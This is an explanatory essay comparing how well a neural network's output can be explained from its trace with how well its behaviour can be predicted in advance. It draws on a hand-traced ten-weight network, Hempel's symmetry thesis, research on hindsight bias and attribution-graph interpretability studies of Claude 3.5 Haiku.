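# Tracing a neural network's output after the fact and predicting its behaviour in advance

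## What a trace records and what a prediction asks

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers write the overall arrangement of the arithmetic. An automatic procedure called training then sets the multipliers, adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, anyone who has a copy of the network can run it on an input, record every intermediate number and so account for the output step by step. Predicting how the same network will behave on inputs it has not yet received is much harder. Gyges writes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people who build such systems know the mathematics and the training recipe, since somebody had to write both as code, but discover "most things about the final network, by trial and error".

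How wide this gap is depends on what one means by accounting for an output and by predicting one, so both need exact terms.

### Weights, activations and traces

A network consists of computing units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Units that share the same inputs form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh give a layer's output as h = g(Wh′ + b), where h′ is the previous layer's output, W the weights, b the biases and g the non-linear function. Without g, two layers in a row would be equivalent to one layer with different weights.

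*Neural Networks*, a lecture page from the French engineering school ESIEE, gives an example in which four standardized measurements of a flower (0.5, −1.0, 2.0 and 1.5) enter a layer of three units. The weighted sums are 1.6, −0.75 and 2.05, and ReLU turns them into 1.6, 0 and 2.05. These are activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. Another flower would produce different activations from the same weights, which stay fixed after training. The same holds for the largest systems. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that when somebody types a request to a chatbot, only the context and the activations change.

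A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and its trace is the complete record of the activations in that run. With the trace and the weights, one can check every multiplication in the pass. The trace adds no information to the weights and the input, since anyone who has both can recompute it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A forward pass takes the tokens so far and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and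 −0.5 for "that", so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The program that runs the model then picks a token. Usually it divides the logits by a number called the temperature, converts them to probabilities, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95; at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. In greedy decoding, the limiting case of temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token. With either method, it appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text to get the next one.

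Greedy decoding is deterministic in theory, meaning that the same model and context give the same string every time, but real hardware does not always repeat a run exactly. Most applications use random sampling instead because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive.

When a program samples its output, a full record has to include the random draw as well as the activations. The activations explain the probabilities 0.44 and 0.33, but if the program then drew "the", they don't explain why it drew "the" rather than "all". The activations are easier to recover than the draw, because once the text exists, one can run it through the network again with the prompt and recompute them.

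### One run traced by hand

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks, as test cases for people who hope to understand networks completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which are the weights and biases that training sets. One of the smallest has ten weights and no biases. It reads two numbers and gives the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two, counting positions from zero.

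The network is recurrent, meaning that it reads its input one number at a time and carries a few activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Here the hidden state has two units and starts at (0, 0). The rules are:

- new hidden state = ReLU(hidden-to-hidden weights × old hidden state + input-to-hidden weights × the number just read)
- logits = hidden-to-output weights × final hidden state

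The trained network errs on about one in 13,000 inputs. After analysing it, ARC wrote a cleaner set of weights by hand that makes no errors. The input-to-hidden weights are +1 and −1. The hidden-to-hidden weights have rows (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), and the hidden-to-output weights have rows (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). With these weights, the network processes the input (3, 5) as follows.

| Step | Weighted sums | After ReLU |
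|---|---|---|
| Read 3 | (3, −3) | (3, 0) |
| Read 5 | (−3 + 5, 3 − 5) = (2, −2) | (2, 0) |
| Compute logits | (2, −2) | no ReLU at this step |

The logit for position 0, which holds the 3, is the larger one, so the output is correct. The whole trace is ten numbers. In this case it also suggests a one-sentence explanation: the first unit stored the 3, the second step subtracted it from the 5, and the first logit was larger because the difference was positive.

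### What a trace costs in a real model

The same method works on a large model, but it requires a computer and a lot of storage. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a forward pass takes roughly 2N operations per token for a network of N parameters, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses this rule. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore performs about 16 billion operations per token.

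There is a further term for attention, the part of the network that brings in information from earlier tokens, and this term grows with the length of the text. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, it overtakes the rest only once the text is longer than about eight times the network's width. (The width is how many numbers represent each token as it passes from layer to layer.)

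The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of a family of models, has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Each layer contains 14,336 of the feed-forward units described above, which makes 458,752 in all, the same number that *Exploring Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons* gives in cataloguing what each unit responds to. The trace also includes other values. *How To Scale Your Model* counts about 20 intermediate values per token for every layer and every unit of width, which for this model comes to 20 × 32 × 4,096, or about 2.6 million numbers per token. At two bytes each, these take up 5.2 megabytes. A thousand-token answer therefore leaves a trace of about 5 gigabytes, and at about 3,000 tokens the trace takes up as much space as the model's weights.

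Even this count leaves out the attention scores. Each layer has 32 attention heads, and each head computes one score for every earlier token, so a token with more than about 2,600 earlier tokens has more attention scores than other activations.

Researchers rarely keep everything. Storing one vector per layer takes about 0.26 megabytes per token for the same model, under the formula in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (2024), and researchers can recompute the rest when they need it. Even saving one vector per token from selected layers substantially slowed generation in the experiments in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026). The local runs took weeks to months, and the stored files came to about 3 terabytes. All of these vectors came from models the researchers could run on their own machines, because a company's interface does not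 expose the activations.

Tracing tools have been improving. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that works on models spread over several graphics processors and captures activations at three points in a layer during the same forward pass that generates the text. Tracing still takes considerable resources, but people can plan for this, and they need to trace each run they care about only once.

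### Three questions about the future

The question "What will the network do?" can mean at least three things. Suppose a company has put a password in its chatbot's instructions and worries that the chatbot will reveal it.

The company may want to know how the chatbot will respond to a particular message. It can find out by running the network on that message. Under greedy decoding, the run gives the response itself; under sampling, it gives the probabilities at each step, and repeated runs show the range of responses. The same forward pass also yields the trace, so prediction and tracing use the same computation when the input is known, as long as a trial run is acceptable as a prediction.

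The company may instead want to know whether any message would make the network output the password. If f is the network with its weights fixed, X is the set of permitted inputs and B is the behaviour, this is the existence question of whether X contains some x for which f(x) shows B. One such x is enough to prove that the answer is yes, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every input in X.

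Or the company may want to know how many leaks to expect in a month of ordinary customer traffic. This is a frequency question, and answering it also requires the input distribution D, which gives the probability of each input. The goal is to find the probability that f(x) shows B when x is drawn from D.

If X is finite and D gives every permitted input a nonzero probability, the frequency is zero exactly when no input produces the behaviour. The existence and frequency questions still call for different evidence. A leak in one message out of a billion hardly changes the monthly estimate, but it changes the answer to the existence question from no to yes, and an attacker who chooses his own messages needs only one that works.

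### What the trace of (3, 5) leaves open

The ten-weight network shows how little of this we can learn from a trace. In the run on (3, 5), the second hidden unit was zero after both steps. Four of the ten weights only pass that unit's value on (two to the next hidden state, two to the logits), so in this run they multiplied zeros and had no effect.

Reversing the signs of the two of these weights that lead to the logits changes the hidden-to-output rows to (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). On (3, 5), the altered network gives the same correct answer as the original, and their traces match in every number, including the hidden states and logits. On (5, 3), both networks pass through the hidden states (5, 0) and (0, 2), but the original gives the logits (−2, 2) and correctly picks position 1, while the altered one gives (2, −2) and picks position 0. The altered network picks position 0 whenever the two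 numbers differ.

The original and altered networks have identical traces on (3, 5), so that trace cannot show whether any pair of unequal numbers makes the network err. No such pair does for the original, but some do for the altered version. A trace also cannot show how often the altered network errs, because that depends on the input distribution, which no trace contains. The altered network errs half the time if both numbers come independently from the same bell curve, as in ARC's tests, never if the pairs always arrive in ascending order, and every time if they always arrive in descending order.

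A trace does apply to some inputs besides its own. Every pair in which the first number is positive and the second is larger activates the same hidden units as (3, 5), and within that region the logits follow one simple formula. When inputs are drawn from a bell curve, an eighth of all pairs fall in this region, and both versions of the network are right on all of them. A network this small has only a few such regions, so a person could go through them all. ARC warns that the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, which rules out this approach for much deeper networks.

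We can also settle the matter for the original network from its weights alone, without a trace. After the first number x₀, the hidden state is (ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀)). The hidden-to-hidden weights combine these two values into −x₀ and +x₀, whatever the sign of x₀. Adding the second number x₁ and carrying the result through to the output gives the logits (x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁) for every possible pair. The first logit is larger exactly when x₀ is the smaller number, so the network is correct on every pair except ties, which have no right answer. Any network's weights likewise determine the answer to the existence question, and to the frequency question once D is specified. It is much less clear whether anyone can extract those answers from billions of weights with a practical amount of effort.

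### The claim, stated as premises

Predicting what training will produce is a different task from predicting what a finished network will do. Gyges correctly observes that nobody can read the training code and work out what poem the finished model will write, but this observation conflates the two tasks.

Some forecasts about training are fairly accurate. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss, a measure of how little probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next, fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. With enough data, L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant fitted to their results, so each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Such a forecast applies to networks that do not exist yet, but it gives only an average over a large body of text and no information about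 any particular poem. The comparison between tracing and predicting starts after training, when the weights are available.

For such a finished network, the claim that explaining is easier than predicting rests on three premises:

1. Every output has a complete trace.
2. The trace explains the output.
3. Traces of past outputs do not settle whether a behaviour can occur on inputs not yet run, or how often it will.

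The first premise holds for anyone who has the weights and, if the program sampled, a record of the random draws. The altered network supports the third premise, with one exception. If the behaviour has already appeared in a past run, the answer to the existence question is yes.

The second premise is more doubtful. Ten numbers and a subtraction satisfactorily explain why the output was position 0. That does not mean 2.6 million numbers per token explain a paragraph of text in the same sense, and Gyges suspects that any bulk summary of them will be either uninformative or still too large to take in.

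The three premises also don't establish that prediction is harder than explanation. The third premise covers only traces, but on the ten-weight network a few lines of algebra were enough to answer the existence question without one. The conclusion needs a further premise, that no feasible method of that kind exists for large networks.

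## Whether explaining an event and predicting it are the same argument

Explaining an output can be easier than predicting it only if the two tasks differ. Hempel and Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and that the only difference is whether someone gives the same argument before or after the event.

### Explanation as deduction

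Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and the level falls because there is more room inside. When the heat reaches the mercury, it expands much more than the glass, so the level rises.

This explanation combines two kinds of statement. Some describe the particular situation (the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and it is in hot water). Hempel and Oppenheim call them antecedent conditions, C₁ to Cₖ. The others are general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ, about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. From the two together one can deduce a sentence E, which describes the event:

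C₁, …, Cₖ and L₁, …, Lᵣ; therefore E.

A sound explanation has to meet four requirements. The description of the event must follow logically from the explanatory statements, and the deduction must need at least one general law. The explanatory statements must also be testable by experiment or observation, and they must be true. Hempel later called such explanations deductive-nomological, from the Greek *nomos*, law.

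None of the four requirements depends on when anyone gives the argument. We explain E when we know it happened and then look for the conditions and laws, and we predict E when we derive it from them before it happens. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises, "if taken account of in time", could have served to predict the event. The explanation that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed fails this test, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

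Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis, or the thesis of structural identity. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), divided it into two claims:

- every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction;
- every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation.

He defended the claim about explanations and left the claim about predictions open.

### Explanations that could not have predicted

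The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the claim about explanations in 1959. His best-known counterexample is paresis, a late form of syphilis that occurs only in people whose earlier syphilis went untreated. Scriven argued that untreated syphilis explains a patient's paresis, because nothing else causes it. But only about 25% of untreated patients develop paresis, according to Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, so a doctor who knew of the infection should have predicted that the patient would not develop it.

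Hempel denied that having syphilis explains why a patient develops paresis. Syphilis is necessary for paresis, but a necessary condition does not in general explain an event. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying one doesn't explain why a person won.

He used skin cancer to show what a fuller explanation would look like. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes some cases, though most people exposed to it stay healthy. Suppose some people are radiation-sensitive, meaning they will develop cancer if exposed. A patient's exposure and sensitivity together explain the cancer, and doctors who knew of both beforehand could have predicted it. But without a separate test for sensitivity, doctors learn of it only when the cancer appears.

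In Scriven's example of a collapsed bridge, investigators rule out an excessive load and external damage, find signs of metal fatigue, and conclude that fatigue brought the bridge down. Only the collapse shows them that the fatigue was severe enough to do so. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing, because the event is an indispensable part of the evidence for one of the premises. He accepted that nobody could have used this argument to predict the collapse. His thesis was only that somebody could have done so if they had known how severe the fatigue was.

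Scriven also cited evolutionary biology, which explains what has evolved but does not predict what will. Hempel, replying to a version of this argument by Stephen Toulmin, separated the history of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The history includes the fact that dinosaurs appeared and later died out, but does not explain why. The theory can help explain the extinction, but only with many further hypotheses about the dinosaurs' surroundings and competitors. Anyone who had those hypotheses in advance could have predicted the extinction with the same probability that the explanation gives it.

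Grünbaum (1962), in *Temporally-Asymmetric Principles, Parity between Explanation and Prediction, and Mechanism Versus Teleology*, gave a general defence of the view that explaining an event and predicting it are the same argument. We can often assert premises about the past when we cannot assert the matching ones about the future, because past events leave records and, with few exceptions, future events do not. He argued that Scriven and other critics had mistaken this difference in what people are entitled to assert for a difference in which conclusions follow from the premises.

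These replies protect the thesis when the explanation is a deduction. Salmon agrees that no counterexample seems possible there, since the thesis then amounts to saying that the conclusion follows from the premises. He thinks paresis does count against Hempel's wider view, which also admits statistical explanations but requires them to make the event probable. The disagreement is over whether naming an event's cause is enough to explain it when the event was unlikely even given that cause. The replies also limit the thesis to someone who has all the premises, and a person who needs a forecast may not be able to get them.

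### Predictions that do not explain

Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole is a counterexample to the claim about predictions. When the sun stands 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole on level ground casts a 10-metre shadow. From the pole's height, the sun's position and the fact that light travels in straight lines, one can deduce the length of the shadow, and this explains it. One can equally well start from the shadow and deduce the height of the pole, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. Salmon's diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow and the shadow doesn't cause the pole. (Nobody is forecasting a future event here. Salmon takes "prediction" in the thesis to cover any inference from the known to the unknown.)

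A sharp fall in a barometer's reading is a good reason to expect a storm, but it does not explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. Hempel considered a similar example, the small whitish spots inside the cheeks that precede the other symptoms of measles. He suggested that we may hesitate to call the spots an explanation because we doubt that a strict law connects them with the disease, since a small local dose of the virus might produce only the spots. That reply does not help with the flagpole, where the same law about light lets us calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height and the height from the shadow. Grünbaum answered that an argument from a mere indicator gives no more understanding after the event than before it. This seems right, since the barometer reading explains the storm no better once the storm has come, but he thereby concedes that some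 good predictions explain nothing.

The ten-weight network provides an example similar to the flagpole. Its first logit is the second number minus the first. If somebody reports that the first number was 3 and the first logit was 2, we can deduce that the second number was 5. But the logit does not explain why the second number was 5, since somebody entered that number before the network computed the logit.

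Some predictions also don't rely on any law. Salmon's example is a man who has tried many figs from one tree, found them all tasteless, and warns a friend that the next one will be too. A company could forecast password leaks in the same way, by counting the leaks in past conversations and expecting a similar rate next month. This is easier than explaining the leaks, because the company doesn't need to know why they happen.

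### The thesis applied to a network

When a network runs, its weights and input are the particular conditions, and the rules for combining them serve as laws. A rule that holds for one trained network is not a law of nature, but it passes a test that Hempel took from Nelson Goodman. Under this test, laws differ from accidental generalisations because they support conclusions about what would have happened in other circumstances. If every member of a school board happens to be bald, we can't conclude that another man would be bald if he joined. But the weights of the ten-weight network determine what it would have done with (5, 3) instead of (3, 5).

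So for someone who has the weights and the input, explaining the output and predicting it are the same argument. The deduction that the network picks position 0 for (3, 5) has the same steps before the run and after it. This is also true of a large language model if it uses greedy decoding and its hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly.

Random sampling reintroduces something like the paresis case. If the program draws a token other than the most probable one, the best single prediction would have been wrong. The random draw is the missing premise, as radiation sensitivity was for the cancer patient. Once the draw is recorded, the output again follows from the premises.

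Prediction is harder in practice partly because the future input is unknown. A company that wants to know what its chatbot will write tomorrow does not have tomorrow's messages. This resembles Scriven's argument from evolution. Grünbaum observed that the environmental changes Scriven cited are outside influences on an open system, and Hempel noted that even astronomers need premises about the future, such as that no unexpected comet will hit Mars. Astronomers can usually neglect such disturbances, but every message to a chatbot is a new outside influence.

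The comparison with the bridge is weaker here. Investigators needed the collapse to learn how bad the fatigue was, but a chatbot's operator can read a message before the network responds to it. The message is the missing premise, so once it is known, the output can be deduced in advance.

A different obstacle arises when the question covers many inputs, as existence and frequency questions do. Scriven compared explaining an event with predicting that same event. Explaining why one message caused a leak and predicting whether any message will cause one are arguments for different conclusions, so the symmetry thesis does not imply that they are equally easy. Much of the apparent advantage of explanation comes from comparing a question about one run with a question about all of them. The proper counterpart to predicting that the network never errs on unequal numbers is explaining why it never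 errs on them, and for the ten-weight network the same few lines of algebra do both. Hempel would not have called that explanation a potential prediction, because a general statement refers to no particular time, but he did hold that it must give good grounds for believing the general statement.

The remaining obstacle is that deducing a model's output may take as much computation as running the model. Hempel and Oppenheim ask whether the premises were available in time, but not how long the deduction takes. This hardly matters for an eclipse, because the calculation can be finished long before the eclipse. For a language model, the obvious way to deduce the output is to do the same forward-pass arithmetic that the model's own computer will do. Running a copy first would give the output in advance, but that is closer to observing the event early than to predicting it.

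Scriven's cases also differ from this one. The doctor who failed to foresee paresis lacked a fact about the patient that more computing time would not have supplied. When the input is known, explaining the output and predicting it take the same forward pass, so computing time does not separate them. It becomes a serious obstacle when a question covers too many inputs to run.

### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

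Even where the two arguments are identical, people who know the outcome may misjudge how easily they could have predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied this tendency, now known as hindsight bias, in three experiments published in 1975. GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias* describes a design in which students read an account of an unfamiliar conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. The experimenters told each of four groups that a different outcome had really happened, and told a fifth group nothing about the result. All five groups then gave the probability they would have assigned to each outcome based on the account. Because everyone had read the same account, the experimenters could attribute differences between the groups to what they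 had been told about the result.

Fischhoff reports in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* that people rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it occurred, whether or not it had occurred and whether or not it was likely. Being told the outcome also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant. In the second experiment, people overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome, and in the third, what others had known. They were largely unaware that being told the outcome had affected their judgments.

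Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and again found hindsight bias. Seda and colleagues (2025), who registered their plan in advance, did not reproduce the original result and concluded that it replicates poorly. The effect is famous, but these mixed results make its size and reliability less certain.

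These experiments used stories about people, but someone reading a network's trace could easily make the same error. In *Hindsight bias*, a later look back at this research, Fischhoff recalls a study of Pearl Harbor in which critics blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack. A large model's trace contains millions of numbers per token, so there are many such signals to pick out afterwards. Suppose an engineer inspects the trace of a password leak and finds that a unit that responds to requests for secrets was highly active. Knowing about the leak, she may conclude that anyone watching this unit would have predicted it. But the unit may have been just as active in thousands of conversations without a leak, and she has no reason to look at those unless she sets out to test her explanation.

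She can reasonably learn from the outcome. Fischhoff distinguishes hindsight bias from genuine learning, and Hempel's self-evidencing explanations are an example of such learning, since the collapse is evidence that the fatigue was severe. The mistake is to treat what she learned from the outcome as something she could have known beforehand.

The remedy is to write down the forecast before anyone sees the result. The engineer might predict that at least half of the messages that push the unit above a stated level will produce a leak, and then run new messages, including some that leave the unit inactive. She must also hide the later part of each trace until she has made her forecast, because the final logits already reveal the next token. If only one in a hundred of the messages above her threshold leads to a leak, the unit's activity did not make the leak foreseeable, however convincing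 it looked in the trace of the original conversation.

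## How much a trace explains about one output

The claim that explaining an output is easy depends on its second premise, that the trace explains the output. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, gave an early reason to doubt this premise. They knew nobody who felt they grasped how a trained network tells a cat from a dog, even though every weight and operation was available to them. In their view, understanding requires a compact description. Three rules make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any short list would leave out many rules that matter.

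They think the difficulty comes from the world that networks learn about. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song mentions red ones, and nobody could work out one of these facts from the others. Networks that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, are hard to compress below about 100,000 parameters, and people can't make sense of even the compressed versions.

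This argument is about whole networks, though, and a single output may depend on only a small part of what the network has learned. A model that names the capital of Texas probably makes little use of what it has learned about balloons. So one output may have a short explanation even if the network as a whole has none. To find that explanation, researchers have to work out which of the millions of numbers in the trace mattered.

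### Attribution by gradients

One approach measures how fast the output changes as one input changes. This rate is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f is the output under study (such as one logit) and xᵢ is one input number. Multiplying the gradient by xᵢ gives a rough measure of that input's contribution. The first logit of the ten-weight network is x₁ − x₀, so on the input (3, 5), x₀ contributes −3 and x₁ contributes +5, which add up to the logit of 2.

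Gradients can miss an input that has already had its full effect. Suppose f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would have been 0 if x had been 0. The method of integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

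With a baseline of 0, the gradient in this example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is ½, so the input's contribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. With several inputs, the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

An input's contribution to the first logit depends on the baseline. The 3 in (3, 5) contributes (3 − 0) × (−1) = −3 if the baseline is (0, 0), and (3 − 5) × (−1) = +2 if the baseline is (5, 3). Both answers are correct, because a 3 in first place lowers the first logit compared with a 0 and raises it compared with a 5. An attribution of this kind explains why the network gave this output instead of the output for a chosen baseline.

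### Activation patching

Researchers can also test an activation directly by replacing it. In activation patching they run the network on two inputs, x and x′, and record the activations. Then they repeat the run on x, overwrite one activation h with its value from the run on x′, let the rest of the forward pass continue, and measure the change:

effect = f(x, with h set to h(x′)) − f(x)

After the network reads the first number, its first hidden unit is 3 on the input (3, 5) and 7 on the input (7, 5). If we replace the 3 with the 7 in the run on (3, 5), the final hidden state becomes (0, 2), the first logit falls from 2 to −2, and the network picks position 1. This is good evidence that the network was using that unit to store the first number.

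Patching the second hidden unit at the same step has no effect, because the unit is zero in both runs. The unit can still affect the output, but a patch shows this only when the two chosen inputs give the unit different values. In a run on (−4, 5) its value is 4, and putting that value into the run on (3, 5) raises the first logit from 2 to 6.

Each patch needs its own forward pass, so testing many activations takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching instead estimates each patch's effect from the gradient, as (h(x′) − h(x)) × ∂f/∂h. For the patch from 3 to 7, this gives 4 × (−1) = −4, which is exactly right. In a large network, the estimate can be inaccurate because the gradient changes between h(x) and h(x′).

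Patching finds the parts of a network that mattered, but Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that it does not reveal what those parts represent. Their method, developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is meant to do both.

### How to build an attribution graph

A language model's neurons make poor units for an explanation, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the output of the model's feed-forward units. The transcoder's own units, which they call features, are far more numerous, but a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero on any given token. In layer ℓ, the features' activations a and the imitated output ŷ are:

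- a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) × x(ℓ))
- ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) × a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) × a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the vector that represents the token when it reaches the layer, W_enc and W_dec are the transcoder's weights, and JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that sets everything below a threshold to zero. The second formula adds up contributions from all layers up to this one, because a feature in one layer can help imitate the output of any later layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely.

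The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. A few hundred labelled numbers are much easier to work with than the millions in a full trace.

Replacing the feed-forward units with the transcoder gives the replacement model, which only approximates the original. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so when researchers study a particular prompt, they add an error term at every layer and token. If the true value is 1.0 and the features produce 0.8, the error term is 0.2. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this match doesn't show that the features are right, because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder missed. The match also holds only for that prompt.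 The error terms are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, so an error term of 0.2 from one prompt would generally be wrong on another.

The attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, also come from the original run. Researchers freeze them, meaning that they treat them as constants, and do the same with the divisors that the model uses to keep its activations on a common scale. After that, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. If feature s has activation a_s and its connection to feature t has weight w, the edge from s to t is:

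A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

A feature's input, before the threshold applies, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same rule for a model that processes both images and text. The attribution graph runs from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the logits. Error terms are nodes with only outgoing edges, because nothing in the graph accounts for them.

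Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight and rescale the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edge weights. If A is the matrix of rescaled weights, the total influence over paths of every length is B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. By default, researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits, which typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. For a prompt that calls for an acronym, this left 55 nodes, while a cutoff of 95% left 236. They then group related features by hand.

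The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model may compute the same output differently. To test it, researchers suppress a group of features in the original model by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values, then check whether later features and the output change as the graph implies.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

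In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. This group and the Texas features both feed into features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features, so the two-step route operates alongside a shortcut. One feature makes "Austin" less likely. Lindsey and colleagues often find features like this late in a model and suspect that these features regulate its confidence.

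The results of the interventions largely matched the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals. The model then named other state capitals. When the researchers instead suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model continued with something other than a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching set of California features. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used a representation of the state, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California. In a joint review with researchers from Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the same intermediate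 step, and the same kind of shortcut, in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google.

Explanations of this kind are less reliable in their details. Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly, and its graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91.

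The tests are also somewhat lenient. The researchers usually suppress several features at once, choose the range of layers with the largest effect, and keep the attention patterns fixed. Some changes in features match the graph automatically because of how the intervention works. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

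### How often the method works

Without error terms, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The original was an 18-layer research model, not Haiku. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, and easier tokens would probably have raised the score.

Two other measures take the error terms into account. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes other than error nodes. On an example that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. A simpler design, with a separate transcoder for each layer,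 scored 0.37 and 0.78.

A separate test is how well the graph predicts the effects of interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The same disturbance produced similar changes in the corrected replacement model and the original one layer later, but the differences grew much larger over the following layers.

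Newer transcoders have brought modest gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a design in which all layers share one limit on the number of active features, instead of each layer having its own fixed limit. In a test on 100 prompts, with 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and the completeness score from 0.894 to 0.902. These scores can be used to compare designs within one test, but not to measure progress since 2025, because the models and prompts differ between tests.

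A full graph can also score highly even when the part people interpret explains much less. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that in earlier work on feature circuits, the smaller circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21. Faithfulness here measures how much of the model's behaviour remains when average values replace everything outside the circuit.

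The most informative figure may be an informal one: Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also warn that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model did. The estimate dates from March 2025 and reflects their own judgement, and a different team might have judged "satisfying" differently. But they had built the method and chosen many of the prompts, so they had little reason to understate their success.

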